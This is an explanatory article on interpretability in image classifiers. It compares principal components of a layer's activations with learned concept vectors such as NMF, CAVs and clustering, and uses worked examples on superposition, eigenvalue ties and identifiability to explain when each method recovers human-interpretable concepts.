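# Principal components and learned concept vectors as interpretable units in vision networks

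## What it means for a direction in a network to be interpretable

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of labels. It has many layers between the pixels and the scores, and each layer turns the picture into a new list of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to explain what those numbers represent in terms a person can understand. They often look for directions, or weighted combinations of the numbers in a layer, whose values rise and fall with something visible in the picture, such as fur, wheels or open water.

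There are two main ways to find such directions. Principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method, finds the directions along which a layer's numbers vary most, called principal components (PCs). The other approach fits each direction to a single concept, using labelled examples or regularities in the numbers, to produce learned concept vectors. Most of the evidence on which kind people understand better comes from a few convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50 and Inception-V3) that classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes.

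### From an image to an activation vector

A convolutional layer applies the same detectors at every position in the image, so its output has a height, a width and one channel per detector. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) presents this output as a cube of numbers that one can slice in several ways.

In ResNet50, a 50-layer network, for example, the last convolutional block turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of positions with 2,048 channels, or 100,352 numbers in all. The 49 numbers in one channel form a coarse map of where that channel's detector fires, and the 2,048 numbers at one position form an activation vector.

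*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) uses one activation vector per position. Because the detectors are the same at every position, the paper treats each vector as a description of a different region of the image and stacks the vectors from all images into one table. A thousand images would give 49,000 rows of 2,048 numbers. Other papers first average over the positions and keep one vector per image, as *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) does in a late layer of Inception-V3 that also has 2,048 channels. Averaging discards location, so a high value can mean that the pattern occurs strongly in one place or weakly in many.

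ResNet50's last block ends with a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, so none of the block's final activations are negative. The network then averages each channel over the 49 positions and computes each class score as a weighted sum of the 2,048 averages, plus a constant. Because that last step is linear, a direction in this layer has the same effect on a class score for every image, which is one reason Zhang and colleagues chose to work there.

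### Neurons, directions and projections

A neuron is one coordinate of the activation vector, which in a convolutional network means one channel. (Some authors use the word for a single cell of the cube, that is, one channel at one position.)

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and an image gives the activation vector (3, 1), where 3 is the first neuron's activation and 1 is the second's. This vector can be plotted as a point three units to the right of the origin and one unit up. A direction is an arrow from the origin, by convention of length one. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a linear combination of neurons in a layer. The arrow (1, 0) is the first neuron, and (0, 1) is the second. The arrow (0.71, 0.71) gives the two neurons equal weights, while (0.71, −0.71) gives them equal and opposite weights.

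The projection of the image onto an arrow is how far the image lies along it, found by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results. It is about 2.8 for (0.71, 0.71) and about 1.4 for (0.71, −0.71). These two numbers hold the same information as the original coordinates, because moving 2.8 steps along the first arrow and 1.4 along the second leads back to the point (3, 1). A basis is a set of directions just large enough to rebuild every activation vector this way. The pair of neurons is a basis, and so is the pair of slanted arrows. The arithmetic is the same in ResNet50's last block, where each vector has 2,048 coordinates.

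The network's architecture may favour the neurons over other directions, although nothing in this arithmetic does. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes different from all others, and training may align meaningful patterns with them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this a privileged basis and contrasts it with a word embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word in a language model. Mixing the embedding's axes together and reversing the mixing in the next set of weights would give an identical model, so it makes little sense to ask what a single axis means. The question does make sense for a privileged basis, but a neuron may still have no single clear meaning.

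Clean patterns may also lie along other directions. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) uses "feature" to mean an interpretable direction, whether or not it coincides with a neuron. Elhage and colleagues found the word harder to define. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes anything a network has learned that people have not. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. The "cat plus car" problem matters to anyone choosing directions because such a mixture is also a direction, with projections and a variance, and PCA does not exclude it.

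### Why single neurons disappoint

Some neurons have a clear meaning. Olah and colleagues describe neurons in InceptionV1, an earlier relative of Inception-V3, that respond to curves at a particular angle, and they give seven lines of evidence for this interpretation. The same network also contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images that the researchers generated to excite this neuron contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork, so no subtle shared property explains its responses. A neuron that responds to several unrelated patterns is called polysemantic. O'Mahony and colleagues describe a neuron in Inception-V3 that fires for both apples and sports scenes, and most of the neurons they examined in that layer were polysemantic to some degree.

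Neurons with several meanings are hard to interpret, and the computation between them is even harder to follow. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations.

Polysemantic neurons can arise in two ways, and the difference affects whether PCs can help. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, illustrate the milder one with a 45-degree rotation. Suppose the two-neuron layer represents stripes along (0.71, 0.71) and water along (0.71, −0.71), and that no ReLU has yet removed the negative values. A striped shirt gives (0.71, 0.71) and a lake gives (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron's activation is 0.71 for both, so it looks polysemantic. But the layer still keeps the two features separate, and rotating the axes is enough to recover them.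 The projection onto the stripes direction is 1 for the shirt and 0 for the lake.

The other cause is superposition. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are not at right angles to one another. Shi and colleagues work through a case with three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. An image that contains only the first feature, at strength 1, has projections of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 onto the three directions. The two −0.5 values are interference, and a ReLU sets them to zero, which recovers the features exactly. If all three features are present at equal strength, however, they cancel and the activation vector is (0, 0), the same as for an image with none of them. The scheme works as long as features are sparse, with few present at once.

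A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* directions at right angles, but the number of *almost* orthogonal directions grows exponentially with *n*, so a layer of 2,048 neurons could in principle represent far more than 2,048 features with little interference between any two. Elhage and colleagues showed something similar in small networks trained to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest, which Elhage and colleagues compare to what PCA might give. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

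It is less certain how far this describes a network like ResNet50. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what to generalise from their toy models. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), finding polysemantic neurons is not enough to show that superposition causes them, and methods that learn large sets of directions can return interpretable ones even without superposition.

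The distinction between rotated features and superposition matters for PCs because PCs are always orthogonal, so a layer of 2,048 neurons has at most 2,048 of them. If the features are merely rotated away from the neurons, PCA can in principle recover their directions, provided the features are uncorrelated and vary by different amounts. If stripes and water vary equally, for example, PCA can't distinguish their directions from any other perpendicular pair in the same plane. Under superposition, no orthogonal set can line up with every feature, so at least some PCs must be mixtures. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) and sparse autoencoders, two of the methods for learning concept vectors, allow directions that are not orthogonal.

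### The senses of "interpretable"

People can't tell what a direction represents from a list of 2,048 weights, so researchers usually show them the images with the largest projections onto it, often with the relevant region highlighted, and then ask them a question. The question differs between studies, so "interpretable" has come to have several meanings.

In one sense, a direction is interpretable if people can name it. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a study of neurons in AlexNet, raters judged whether a written description of what a neuron's images showed was valid, and a neuron with a valid description counted as interpretable. This standard is fairly lenient, since one acceptable phrase is enough even if other people would have chosen a different one. For one neuron in the study, the automatic label was "crosswalk" and the human label was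 "horizontal lines".

A stricter requirement is that people agree on a direction's name. Zhang and colleagues measured this by asking participants to tag each direction with a word or two and checking how consistent the answers were. But agreement depends on the language having a suitable word. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives the example of the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water, which is a familiar sight but has no good name. People might also agree perfectly on a name and still be unable to tell the directions it describes apart. GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), for example, has several detectors that fit the name "floppy ear" but differ in how far the ears droop and in what surrounds them.

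A person can also recognise a direction without naming it. In the matching task of Zhang and colleagues, participants saw a highlighted region of an image and picked which of five directions it belonged to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, asked people to click where they expected a direction to fire in a new image and, in a separate task, to describe the direction in words. They scored the descriptions on how well they fit the images and how much people agreed, and recorded each person's confidence because people can be sure of a wrong interpretation. The pointing and describing scores rose and fell together across the six networks tested, but they are averages over hundreds of directions, so an individual direction may still be easy to point to and hard to describe, or the reverse.

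In the least demanding sense, a direction is interpretable if people see some coherent pattern along it. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) showed participants two versions of the same visualisation, one ordered along the direction and one shuffled, and asked which changed coherently from left to right. O'Mahony and colleagues used an intruder test, in which people look for the one image that does not belong. Neither task requires people to name the pattern. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) equates interpretability with visual coherence but also requires people to apply the pattern to new images, so its standard is partly one of recognition.

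### Fidelity

Fidelity concerns how well a chosen set of directions preserves the network's output, whereas the senses above all concern a person's understanding. To measure it, one reconstructs the activations using only their projections onto those directions, runs the rest of the network on the result, and compares the output with the original.

One set of directions can rebuild a layer's activations less accurately than another and still preserve the network's behaviour better, so accuracy and behaviour need separate checks. In the two-neuron layer, suppose the rest of the network adds the neurons, so the activation vector (3, 1) gives an output of 4. Keeping only the first neuron rebuilds the vector as (3, 0), which gives an output of 3. Keeping only the arrow (0.71, 0.71) rebuilds it as (2, 2), which is further from (3, 1) than (3, 0) is but still gives an output of 4.

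Fidelity is also a property of a set of directions, whereas each direction is interpretable or not on its own. Any complete basis, including the 2,048 raw neurons, has perfect fidelity but is far too large for anyone to take in. Dey and colleagues make the same point about completeness, a related idea that they measure partly by the share of variance a set of directions captures. They write that the most complete explanation of a layer would be the equation for its computation, which hardly anyone would find enlightening. Conversely, a direction might be easy to name but play no part in the network's decisions. Evidence that a feature's value can be read from a layer therefore doesn't show that the network behaves the same when the recovered features replace the original activations, and Shi and colleagues treat these as separate claims.

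### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

The question of whether PCs are interpretable is usually comparative, and the answer depends on what they are compared with. Dey and colleagues compared PCs with neurons in AlexNet and found PCs more interpretable. Zhang and colleagues compared PCs with NMF directions and clusters in newer networks and found the NMF directions the most interpretable. These findings do not conflict. Many neurons are polysemantic, so PCs can easily be more interpretable than neurons and still be less interpretable than NMF directions.

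Neurons can't serve as a common baseline for the second comparison either. The 2024 study by Colin and colleagues compared NMF directions with neurons in ResNet50 and VGG16, but included no PCs. Its margin over neurons can't be compared with the one Dey and colleagues found for PCs, because the two studies used different networks and tested different senses of "interpretable". Participants in one study matched new images to a pattern, while those in the other picked out an ordered sequence.

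People could see a pattern in the images along a direction and still disagree about what to call it. For example, a principal component (PC) in the same layer as the neuron for cat faces, car fronts and cat legs might run from vehicles at one end to animals at the other. People who saw images sorted along the PC would probably notice the order, which they could hardly do with the neuron. But if they were asked what the animal end responds to, some might write "dog", others "fur" and others "grass". Nearly everyone would give the same answer for a learned concept vector that fired only for cat faces.

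## Computing the principal components of a layer

PCA uses only a layer's activations, without labels, so a PC aligns with a human concept only if that concept shapes the layer's variance in the right way. That depends on how often concepts occur, which of them occur together, and how the layer encodes them.

### The procedure

The calculation starts from a sample of activation vectors. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) ran about a million random ImageNet images through InceptionV1 and kept the vector at one random position in each. They took this sampling scheme from *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. Always using the centre would have favoured whatever photographers put in the middle of a picture. They also skipped the outermost positions, where the edge of the image distorts the activations.

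The alternative is to keep every position, but this takes much more memory. For ResNet50's last block, a million images would give 49 million vectors, which take up about 400 gigabytes, compared with 8 gigabytes for one position per image. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) kept every position in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, a study of small image changes that make networks misclassify. This is practical for smaller samples.

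Averaging over positions also gives one vector per image, but it favours patterns that fill the picture. Suppose a pattern appears at strength 1 in half of all images. If it fills the picture, its variance is 0.25 whether we average or sample one random position per image. If it covers only one of the 49 positions, its variance is about 0.01 with random sampling and about 0.0001 with averaging.

The remaining steps are the same for any network. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) uses them on language models.

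1. Stack the *n* sampled vectors as the rows of a table, with one column per neuron.
2. Centre the table by subtracting each column's mean from that column. Call the result X.
3. Compute the covariance matrix C = XᵀX / *n*. Its diagonal holds each neuron's variance. The other entries are covariances, which are positive for two neurons that tend to be above their means together and negative for two that tend to alternate.
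4. Find the eigenvectors of C, which are the unit vectors **v** for which C**v** = λ**v**. The number λ is the eigenvalue.
5. Sort the eigenvectors by eigenvalue, largest first. These are the PCs.

The principal components (PCs) are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix C. The variance of the projections onto a unit vector **v** is **v**ᵀC**v**, and the vector that maximizes it, PC1, satisfies C**v** = λ**v**. The variance along PC1 is its eigenvalue λ. PC2 has the greatest variance among the directions perpendicular to PC1, and each later PC has the greatest variance among the directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The eigenvalues add up to the layer's total variance, so dividing one by the total gives that PC's share. Dey and colleagues found that the first 42 PCs account for 80% of the variance in one AlexNet layer.

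Many programs skip the covariance matrix and apply a singular value decomposition directly to X, which gives the same directions. The first *k* PCs rebuild the centred activations with less squared error than any other *k* directions, and PCA optimises nothing else. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* that nothing in this objective favours PCs that have a meaning.

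### Two concepts that never occur together

A layer with two neurons is enough to show how PCA can mix concepts. Suppose the first neuron represents concept A and the second represents concept B, so an image containing A gives activations (1, 0) and an image containing B gives (0, 1). Each concept appears in 20% of images and they never appear together, so the other 60% contain neither.

The mean activation vector is (0.2, 0.2). Each neuron has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Their covariance is the average product of their activations minus the product of their means, or 0 − 0.04 = −0.04. So the covariance matrix has 0.16 on the diagonal and −0.04 off it.

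Its eigenvectors are (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 0.20, and (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 0.12. PC1 therefore accounts for 62.5% of the variance. The images have these projections after centring:

| Image contains | Share of images | Activation vector | Projection onto PC1 | Projection onto PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| B | 20% | (0, 1) | −0.71 | 0.42 |
| Neither | 60% | (0, 0) | 0 | −0.28 |

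PC1 means "A rather than B" and PC2 means "either A or B". Neither PC is A or B, although the layer had a separate neuron for each. (NMF returns A and B exactly on the same images.)

The images with the largest projections onto PC1 all show A, so someone who looked only at those images might well label the component "A". The images at the other end show what PC1 contrasts with A. Interpreting a PC therefore requires images from both ends, while one set is enough for a neuron after a ReLU. Dey and colleagues (2020) similarly say that the two ends of a PC represent opposite concepts and that its zero point is the average activation vector.

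The sign of a principal component is arbitrary. If **v** is an eigenvector, then so is −**v**, with the same variance, so two programs can return opposite signs from the same data. Researchers can fix the sign by convention, such as making the weight with the largest absolute value positive, but this doesn't affect what the component means. When Yeh and colleagues compared directions with known concepts, they tried both signs of every direction and kept the better match.

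### Ties between eigenvalues

If A and B instead occur independently, each still in 20% of images, then 4% of images contain both. The variances remain 0.16 but the covariance becomes zero, so every direction in the plane has a variance of 0.16. As with stripes and water earlier, any perpendicular pair of directions can be the PCs.

In practice, chance differences in the sample break the tie. If one sample gives variances of 0.163 and 0.158 and a covariance of 0.004, PC1 lies 29 degrees to one side of A. A second sample with a covariance of −0.004 would put it 29 degrees to the other side, and a difference that small is ordinary sampling error for 1,000 images. The axes are much more stable when the eigenvalues are well apart. With the same variances and the earlier covariance of −0.04, PC1 stays within 2 degrees of (1, −1)/√2.

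Eigenvalues in a real layer rarely tie exactly, but near-ties cause the same trouble. When two PCs have nearly equal eigenvalues, the plane they span may be stable from sample to sample while the axes within it rotate freely, so it makes little sense to name each axis separately.

Mutually exclusive concepts can also produce tied eigenvalues. If three such concepts each have their own neuron and each appear in 20% of images, the eigenvalues are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.08. The smallest belongs to the direction "any of the three", and the other two PCs can be any perpendicular pair of contrasts between the concepts. ImageNet assigns each image a single class, so concepts closely linked to classes will tend to exclude one another.

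Superposition adds a further problem. If three independent concepts lie in two dimensions, at 120 degrees to one another, and each appears in 20% of images, every direction again has the same variance, 0.24. Even without this tie, PCA could return only two directions for the three concepts. If the first concept appeared in half of all images, for example, PC1 would align with it, but PC2 would have to be perpendicular to PC1 and would contrast the second concept with the third.

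### Choices that change the answer

The worked example used centred activations. Some researchers skip centring and apply the singular value decomposition to the raw table, which replaces the covariances with average products. When A and B never occur together, those averages are 0.2 on the diagonal and 0 off it, so the two eigenvalues are equal. If B instead appears in only 10% of images, the uncentred method recovers A and B exactly, whereas centred PCA gives a first direction of about (0.97, −0.26), which is mostly A with some "not B".

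For independent concepts, centred PCA works better instead. It recovers A and B if one is more common than the other, but the uncentred method mixes them, because two neurons whose activations are never negative have a positive average product if they sometimes fire together. In a layer after a ReLU, the first uncentred direction usually resembles the average activation vector and indicates little beyond the fact that the layer is active.

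The choice of images matters at least as much. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* warns that its results depend on the data sampled, and PCA has the same weakness. If a concept is equally strong in every image in the sample, it has no variance and centred PCA can't find it. PCs computed from photographs of a single class therefore tend to describe how those photographs differ, perhaps in pose or background, rather than what they share. A sample from all classes brings out the differences between classes, but rare concepts contribute little to its variance. A concept in 1% of images must be about four times as strong as one in 20% to have the same variance.

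So the PCs depend on the images as well as the network, and a different sample of images can change them even if the network stays the same. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues more broadly that decomposing activations in isolation, whether with PCA, sparse autoencoders or single neurons, is likely to yield features of the activations rather than of the model.

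Researchers must also decide whether to take activations before or after the ReLU, since PCA works with both. Mikriukov and colleagues applied PCA to mean-centred activations, and used a ReLU to remove negative values for NMF, which can't handle them. Features that were at right angles may no longer be so after a ReLU. In the earlier example with stripes at (0.71, 0.71) and water at (0.71, −0.71), the ReLU turns the lake's vector into (0.71, 0), which is only 45 degrees from stripes. PCs are always at right angles to each other, so no pair can then match both. But the activations after the ReLU are the input to the next layer, and using them also suits a comparison with NMF, because both methods then work from the same numbers.

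### Tests with known factors

Researchers can check PCA properly only when they already know what it should find. In 2020, Dey and colleagues built such a case from Gabor filters, small detectors for striped patterns. Each filter responds to stripes with a particular spacing (frequency), angle and position of the light and dark bands (phase). The researchers made 28 filters, the number of Gabor filters in InceptionV1's first layer, and chose the frequency, angle and phase of each at random.

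They then applied several methods to the bank's activations, first with three components and then with six. For each component, they took 32 evenly spaced points between the lowest and highest observed values, generated an image to match each point, and checked whether frequency, angle or phase changed steadily from one image to the next.

One of the methods was independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose projections are statistically independent, not just uncorrelated. *The Knowledge Microscope* describes ICA as starting like PCA, then rescaling the activations so that every direction has the same variance, and finally searching for directions along which the values look least like a bell curve. ICA can therefore distinguish between directions of equal variance, which PCA can't. When A and B are independent, for example, every direction has the same variance, but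 the projections differ in skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that is zero for a bell curve. The skewness is 1.5 along A or B, about 1.1 along (1, 1)/√2 and zero along (1, −1)/√2.

PCA found frequency and phase in the Gabor bank but missed angle, whether it used three components or six. ICA found all three properties. Neither NMF nor locally linear embedding, which is designed to preserve the distances between neighbouring points, found any of them.

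Dey and colleagues suggest that PCA missed angle because its components have to be orthogonal. That is plausible, but a bank of filters also may not encode angle along a straight line. They attribute NMF's failure to its exclusion of negative values. Their method of generating images may also have contributed, because it matched the direction of an activation vector and ignored its length. Moving along one NMF component with the others at zero changes only the length, so every image in the row would have had the same target, which makes the test weak evidence against NMF.

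The same paper then applied ICA and PCA to InceptionV1's first two layers. No one knows the true factors there, so the researchers looked for seven likely ones from an earlier study that had sorted the neurons by hand: frequency, angle, phase and four colour contrasts. With 16 components, ICA found all seven in both layers. PCA found five in the first layer, missing frequency and the green-red contrast, and six in the second, missing only the green-red contrast.

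PCA found frequency but not angle in the synthetic bank, and angle but not frequency in InceptionV1's first layer, so it doesn't seem to miss the same property every time. However, people made these judgements by eye, knowing what they hoped to see, and the paper includes a warning about confirmation bias. It covers only two layers, partly because no one had clear hypotheses about the later ones.

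Yeh and colleagues generated images in which each of 15 kinds of shape appeared independently with a probability of one half, and trained a network on labels that depended on only five of the shapes. Study participants then saw the ten image patches closest to each direction and picked the shape that the patches had in common. They identified 3.9 of the five relevant shapes on average from five PCs, and all five from five concept vectors that Yeh and colleagues had trained to preserve the network's predictions.

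One of the PCs showed two shapes in all ten of its patches. Equally common, independent shapes are close to the tied case above, so one would expect such a mixture unless the network encoded the shapes at different strengths.

### When PCA recovers the true factors

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, turned these observations into exact conditions. They assume that a fixed number of true factors generated the images, and that the activations are a linear mixture of those factors with as many dimensions as factors. PCA is then certain to recover every factor, up to order and sign, if three conditions hold:

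- The factors are uncorrelated.
- Their variances are all different, and none is zero.
- The layer encodes them along orthogonal directions, all at the same scale.

Each version of the worked example breaks a condition. Concepts that never occur together are correlated, independent concepts of equal frequency have equal variances, and three concepts in two dimensions can't all be orthogonal to each other.

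The proof uses the fact that projections onto different PCs are always uncorrelated. If the true factors are also uncorrelated and the layer encodes them orthogonally, the PCs can differ from the factors only by a rotation or reflection. A rotation that mixed two factors with different variances would make the projections correlated, so if all the variances differ, the PCs match the factors except for order and sign.

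ICA does not require orthogonality and works for any invertible linear encoding, but the factors must be fully independent, and at most one of them may follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). When the data are Gaussian, neither method can recover the factors in general, because the mean and covariance describe such data completely. *Orthogonal Dendritic Intrinsic Networks* (2026) notes that PCA recovers a linear transformation of Gaussian noise only up to a rotation. Like PCA, ICA fails on the first version of the worked example, because it returns uncorrelated projections and A and B are correlated.

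Leemann and colleagues tested the methods on Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn scenes with six known factors such as object colour, size and orientation. They scored each set of directions from 0 to 1 on how closely it matched the factors one to one. When the factors were uncorrelated, ICA scored 0.65 in a small classifier with six neurons in its final layer, compared with 0.34 for PCA and 0.29 for the raw neurons. When they made floor and background colour moderately correlated, ICA fell to 0.31 and PCA scored 0.37. Under the strongest correlation, ICA led again, 0.41 to 0.24. ICA's advantage over PCA therefore depends a good deal on the factors being independent.

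PCA did worse on four image-generating networks whose training encouraged one factor per neuron. When the factors were correlated, it scored 5% to 75% below the raw neurons in all 12 comparisons. The raw neurons were a strong baseline because training had already pushed them towards the factors. The largest losses came from DipVAE, whose training pushes the neurons towards equal variance. This may well explain the losses, because PCA's axes are arbitrary when the variances are equal.

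Real photographs come without a list of true factors, so Leemann and colleagues compared directions from a ResNet50 trained on bird species with human annotations of the birds. The PCA and ICA directions matched the annotations poorly. The researchers' own method, which looks for directions that respond to separate parts of the image, usually did better. One direction it found runs from black birds to white ones, so contrasts between opposites are not unique to PCA, and some of them are good concepts.

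Leemann and colleagues thought orthogonal encoding unlikely in practice. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* agrees that real features tend to correlate or overlap, and adds that much of what researchers want to find depends on context, which overall variance doesn't capture. It recommends PCA mainly as a baseline and for small-scale work, but is more open to ICA. Early studies found that ICA had no advantage over sparse autoencoders, but Liu and Han reported comparable performance in 2026 and attributed the earlier results to implementations poorly suited to neural networks.

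## Learning concept vectors with and without labels

In the worked example, PCA mixes A and B because it ranks directions by variance alone. Methods that learn concept vectors add another requirement. They may fit a direction to images where people have marked the concept, or they may assume that concepts form clusters, add up without cancelling, or appear only a few at a time. Each assumption gives different vectors from the same activations.

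### Fitting a direction to labels

One can treat a concept vector as the weights of a detector for that concept. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi trained such detectors, mostly on AlexNet. They used Broden, a collection of over 60,000 images with human labels for objects, parts, materials, colours and other concepts. For concepts with labelled pixels, the procedure has three steps.

1. Convert each channel's map to ones and zeros, with a one wherever the activation is in that channel's top 0.5%.
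2. Multiply each map by a weight, add the results, and squeeze the total into the range 0 to 1. This gives a probability that the concept is present at each position.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability moves away from the label.

The final weights are the concept vector. Since most concepts cover few pixels, a detector that always output "absent" would rarely be wrong. Fong and Vedaldi therefore made errors on the concept's own pixels count more. If a concept covers 5% of pixels, an error there counts 19 times as much as an error elsewhere.

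A second version only predicts whether an image contains the concept. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the learned weights matched or beat the best single channel for 75.7% of concepts on the pixel task and 88.1% on the image task. The exceptions were mostly rare concepts or very small objects. Of the 133 concepts where the learned weights did worse on the image task, 103 had at most 20 positive training images, which is too few to fit a weight for every channel.

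Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, learn concept vectors without labelled pixels. They collect images of a concept such as stripes (30 were enough in some experiments) and a set of random images, then train a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for the two sets. The concept activation vector (CAV) is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept's side. They don't average activations over positions, so a CAV in ResNet50's last block would have 100,352 weights, with separate weights for stripes in the top left and in the centre.

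The simplest method that uses labels is to subtract the mean activation vector of images without the concept from the mean of those with it. In the worked example, the images with A have mean (1, 0). A quarter of the remaining images contain B, so their mean is (0, 0.25) and the difference is (1, −0.25). Its cosine similarity with A is 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The weight on B is negative because A's presence predicts B's absence. A linear classifier can avoid this error. A least-squares fit to the labels for A gives exactly (1, 0), since the first neuron's activation predicts those labels perfectly.

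The concept vector also depends on the choice of counterexamples. If we compare images of A only with images of B, the difference of means is (1, −1), the direction of PC1. Kim and colleagues sometimes train "relative" CAVs to capture this kind of contrast, for example stripes against dots and meshes.

### How the labelled images shape the vector

Suppose B appeared in 60% of images instead of 20%, still never with A. The difference of means for A would become (1, −0.75), and its cosine with A would fall to 0.8, even though the network had not changed.

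Real datasets can cause much larger shifts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues learned CAVs for 32 concepts in a ResNet18 scene classifier, once from each of two labelled datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. The cosine similarity between a concept's two vectors averaged only about 0.08. Yet on images from its own dataset, a vector ranked a random image with the concept above one without it about 90% of the time. The researchers suspect that differences between the datasets are responsible. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images.

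When a layer has hundreds of neurons, many directions separate the same two sets of images, so two accurate concept activation vectors (CAVs) for the same concept can be nearly perpendicular. A CAV's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the network uses its direction. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend learning CAVs from labelled images that resemble the network's training data.

The random counterexamples also add noise. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) found that a CAV's variance falls roughly as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples. Using four times as many examples would therefore roughly halve the typical deviation, but would not remove a consistent difference between two datasets.

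Even a meaningless set of images produces a CAV. To screen out meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues measure the share of a class's images whose class score rises with a small step along the vector. They retrain the CAV, typically 500 times, against different random images and keep the concept only if the share differs consistently from one half. Passing this test doesn't show that the vector represents only the intended concept. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties in the CEO photographs.

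Some concepts are also hard to read from a network. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers for the Broden concepts on the features of a ResNet18, and compared their performance with that of a scene network on its own classes. The median precision score, adjusted for how common each label is, was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for classes. One existing method explained the class "bathroom" with toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom". The comparison favours the classes, because the scene network was trained on them directly. Even so, a poorly learned concept is a doubtful explanation for a class that the network recognises well.

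### Clustering image segments

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) points out that several methods without concept labels solve versions of one problem. They approximate the table of activations X by a table of weights Z times a list of directions D, and minimise the squared error ‖X − ZD‖². The methods differ in the constraints they place on Z and D. The last column of the table below shows the consequences for an image that contains both A and B.

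| Method | Weights Z | Directions D | An image with both A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | A single 1, the rest 0 | Free | One cluster, which may be "A and B" |
| PCA | Free | Orthogonal | A sum of PCs, with positive or negative weights |
| NMF | Non-negative | Non-negative | A plus B |
| SAE | Mostly zero, computed by a small network | Free | A plus B, or a separate "A and B" |

The k-means algorithm assigns each activation vector to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the mean of its members, and repeats. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduces ACE, a method that applies k-means to pieces of images. ACE takes 50 images of one class and cuts each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the pieces range from patches of texture to whole objects. It pads each piece with grey to the standard input size,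 passes it through Inception-V3, and uses k-means to sort the resulting activations into 25 clusters.

ACE then keeps the 40 segments nearest each cluster's centre and drops clusters that are rare in the class, such as a cluster of many grass segments from a single photograph. The remaining clusters replace human labels, and ACE scores their importance with the CAV procedure.

In an intruder test by Ghorbani and colleagues, 30 people found the odd segment 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts. When participants described clusters in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. These scores are high, but ACE had already removed the segments far from each cluster's centre, and the study did not include PCs.

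A cluster can also be too narrow. ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three concepts, and Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network distinguishes them or the clustering split one concept. With 25 clusters per class, some duplication is likely.

### Splitting singular vectors into clusters

Clustering can also separate directions that PCA has mixed. In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) start by averaging each channel over positions, then applying a singular value decomposition. This gives orthogonal singular vectors, like the uncentred version of PCA described earlier.

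They then rank the vectors by their effect on a class score instead of by variance. For each image, they multiply its projection onto a vector by how fast the class score changes along that vector (the gradient). A vector ranks highly for a class if the average product is much larger for images of that class than for other images.

Finally, they cluster the images with the highest projections onto each top-ranked vector. Hierarchical clustering, which merges the most similar images step by step, determines the number of clusters, and k-means refines them. They discard very small clusters and use the mean activation of each remaining cluster as a concept vector.

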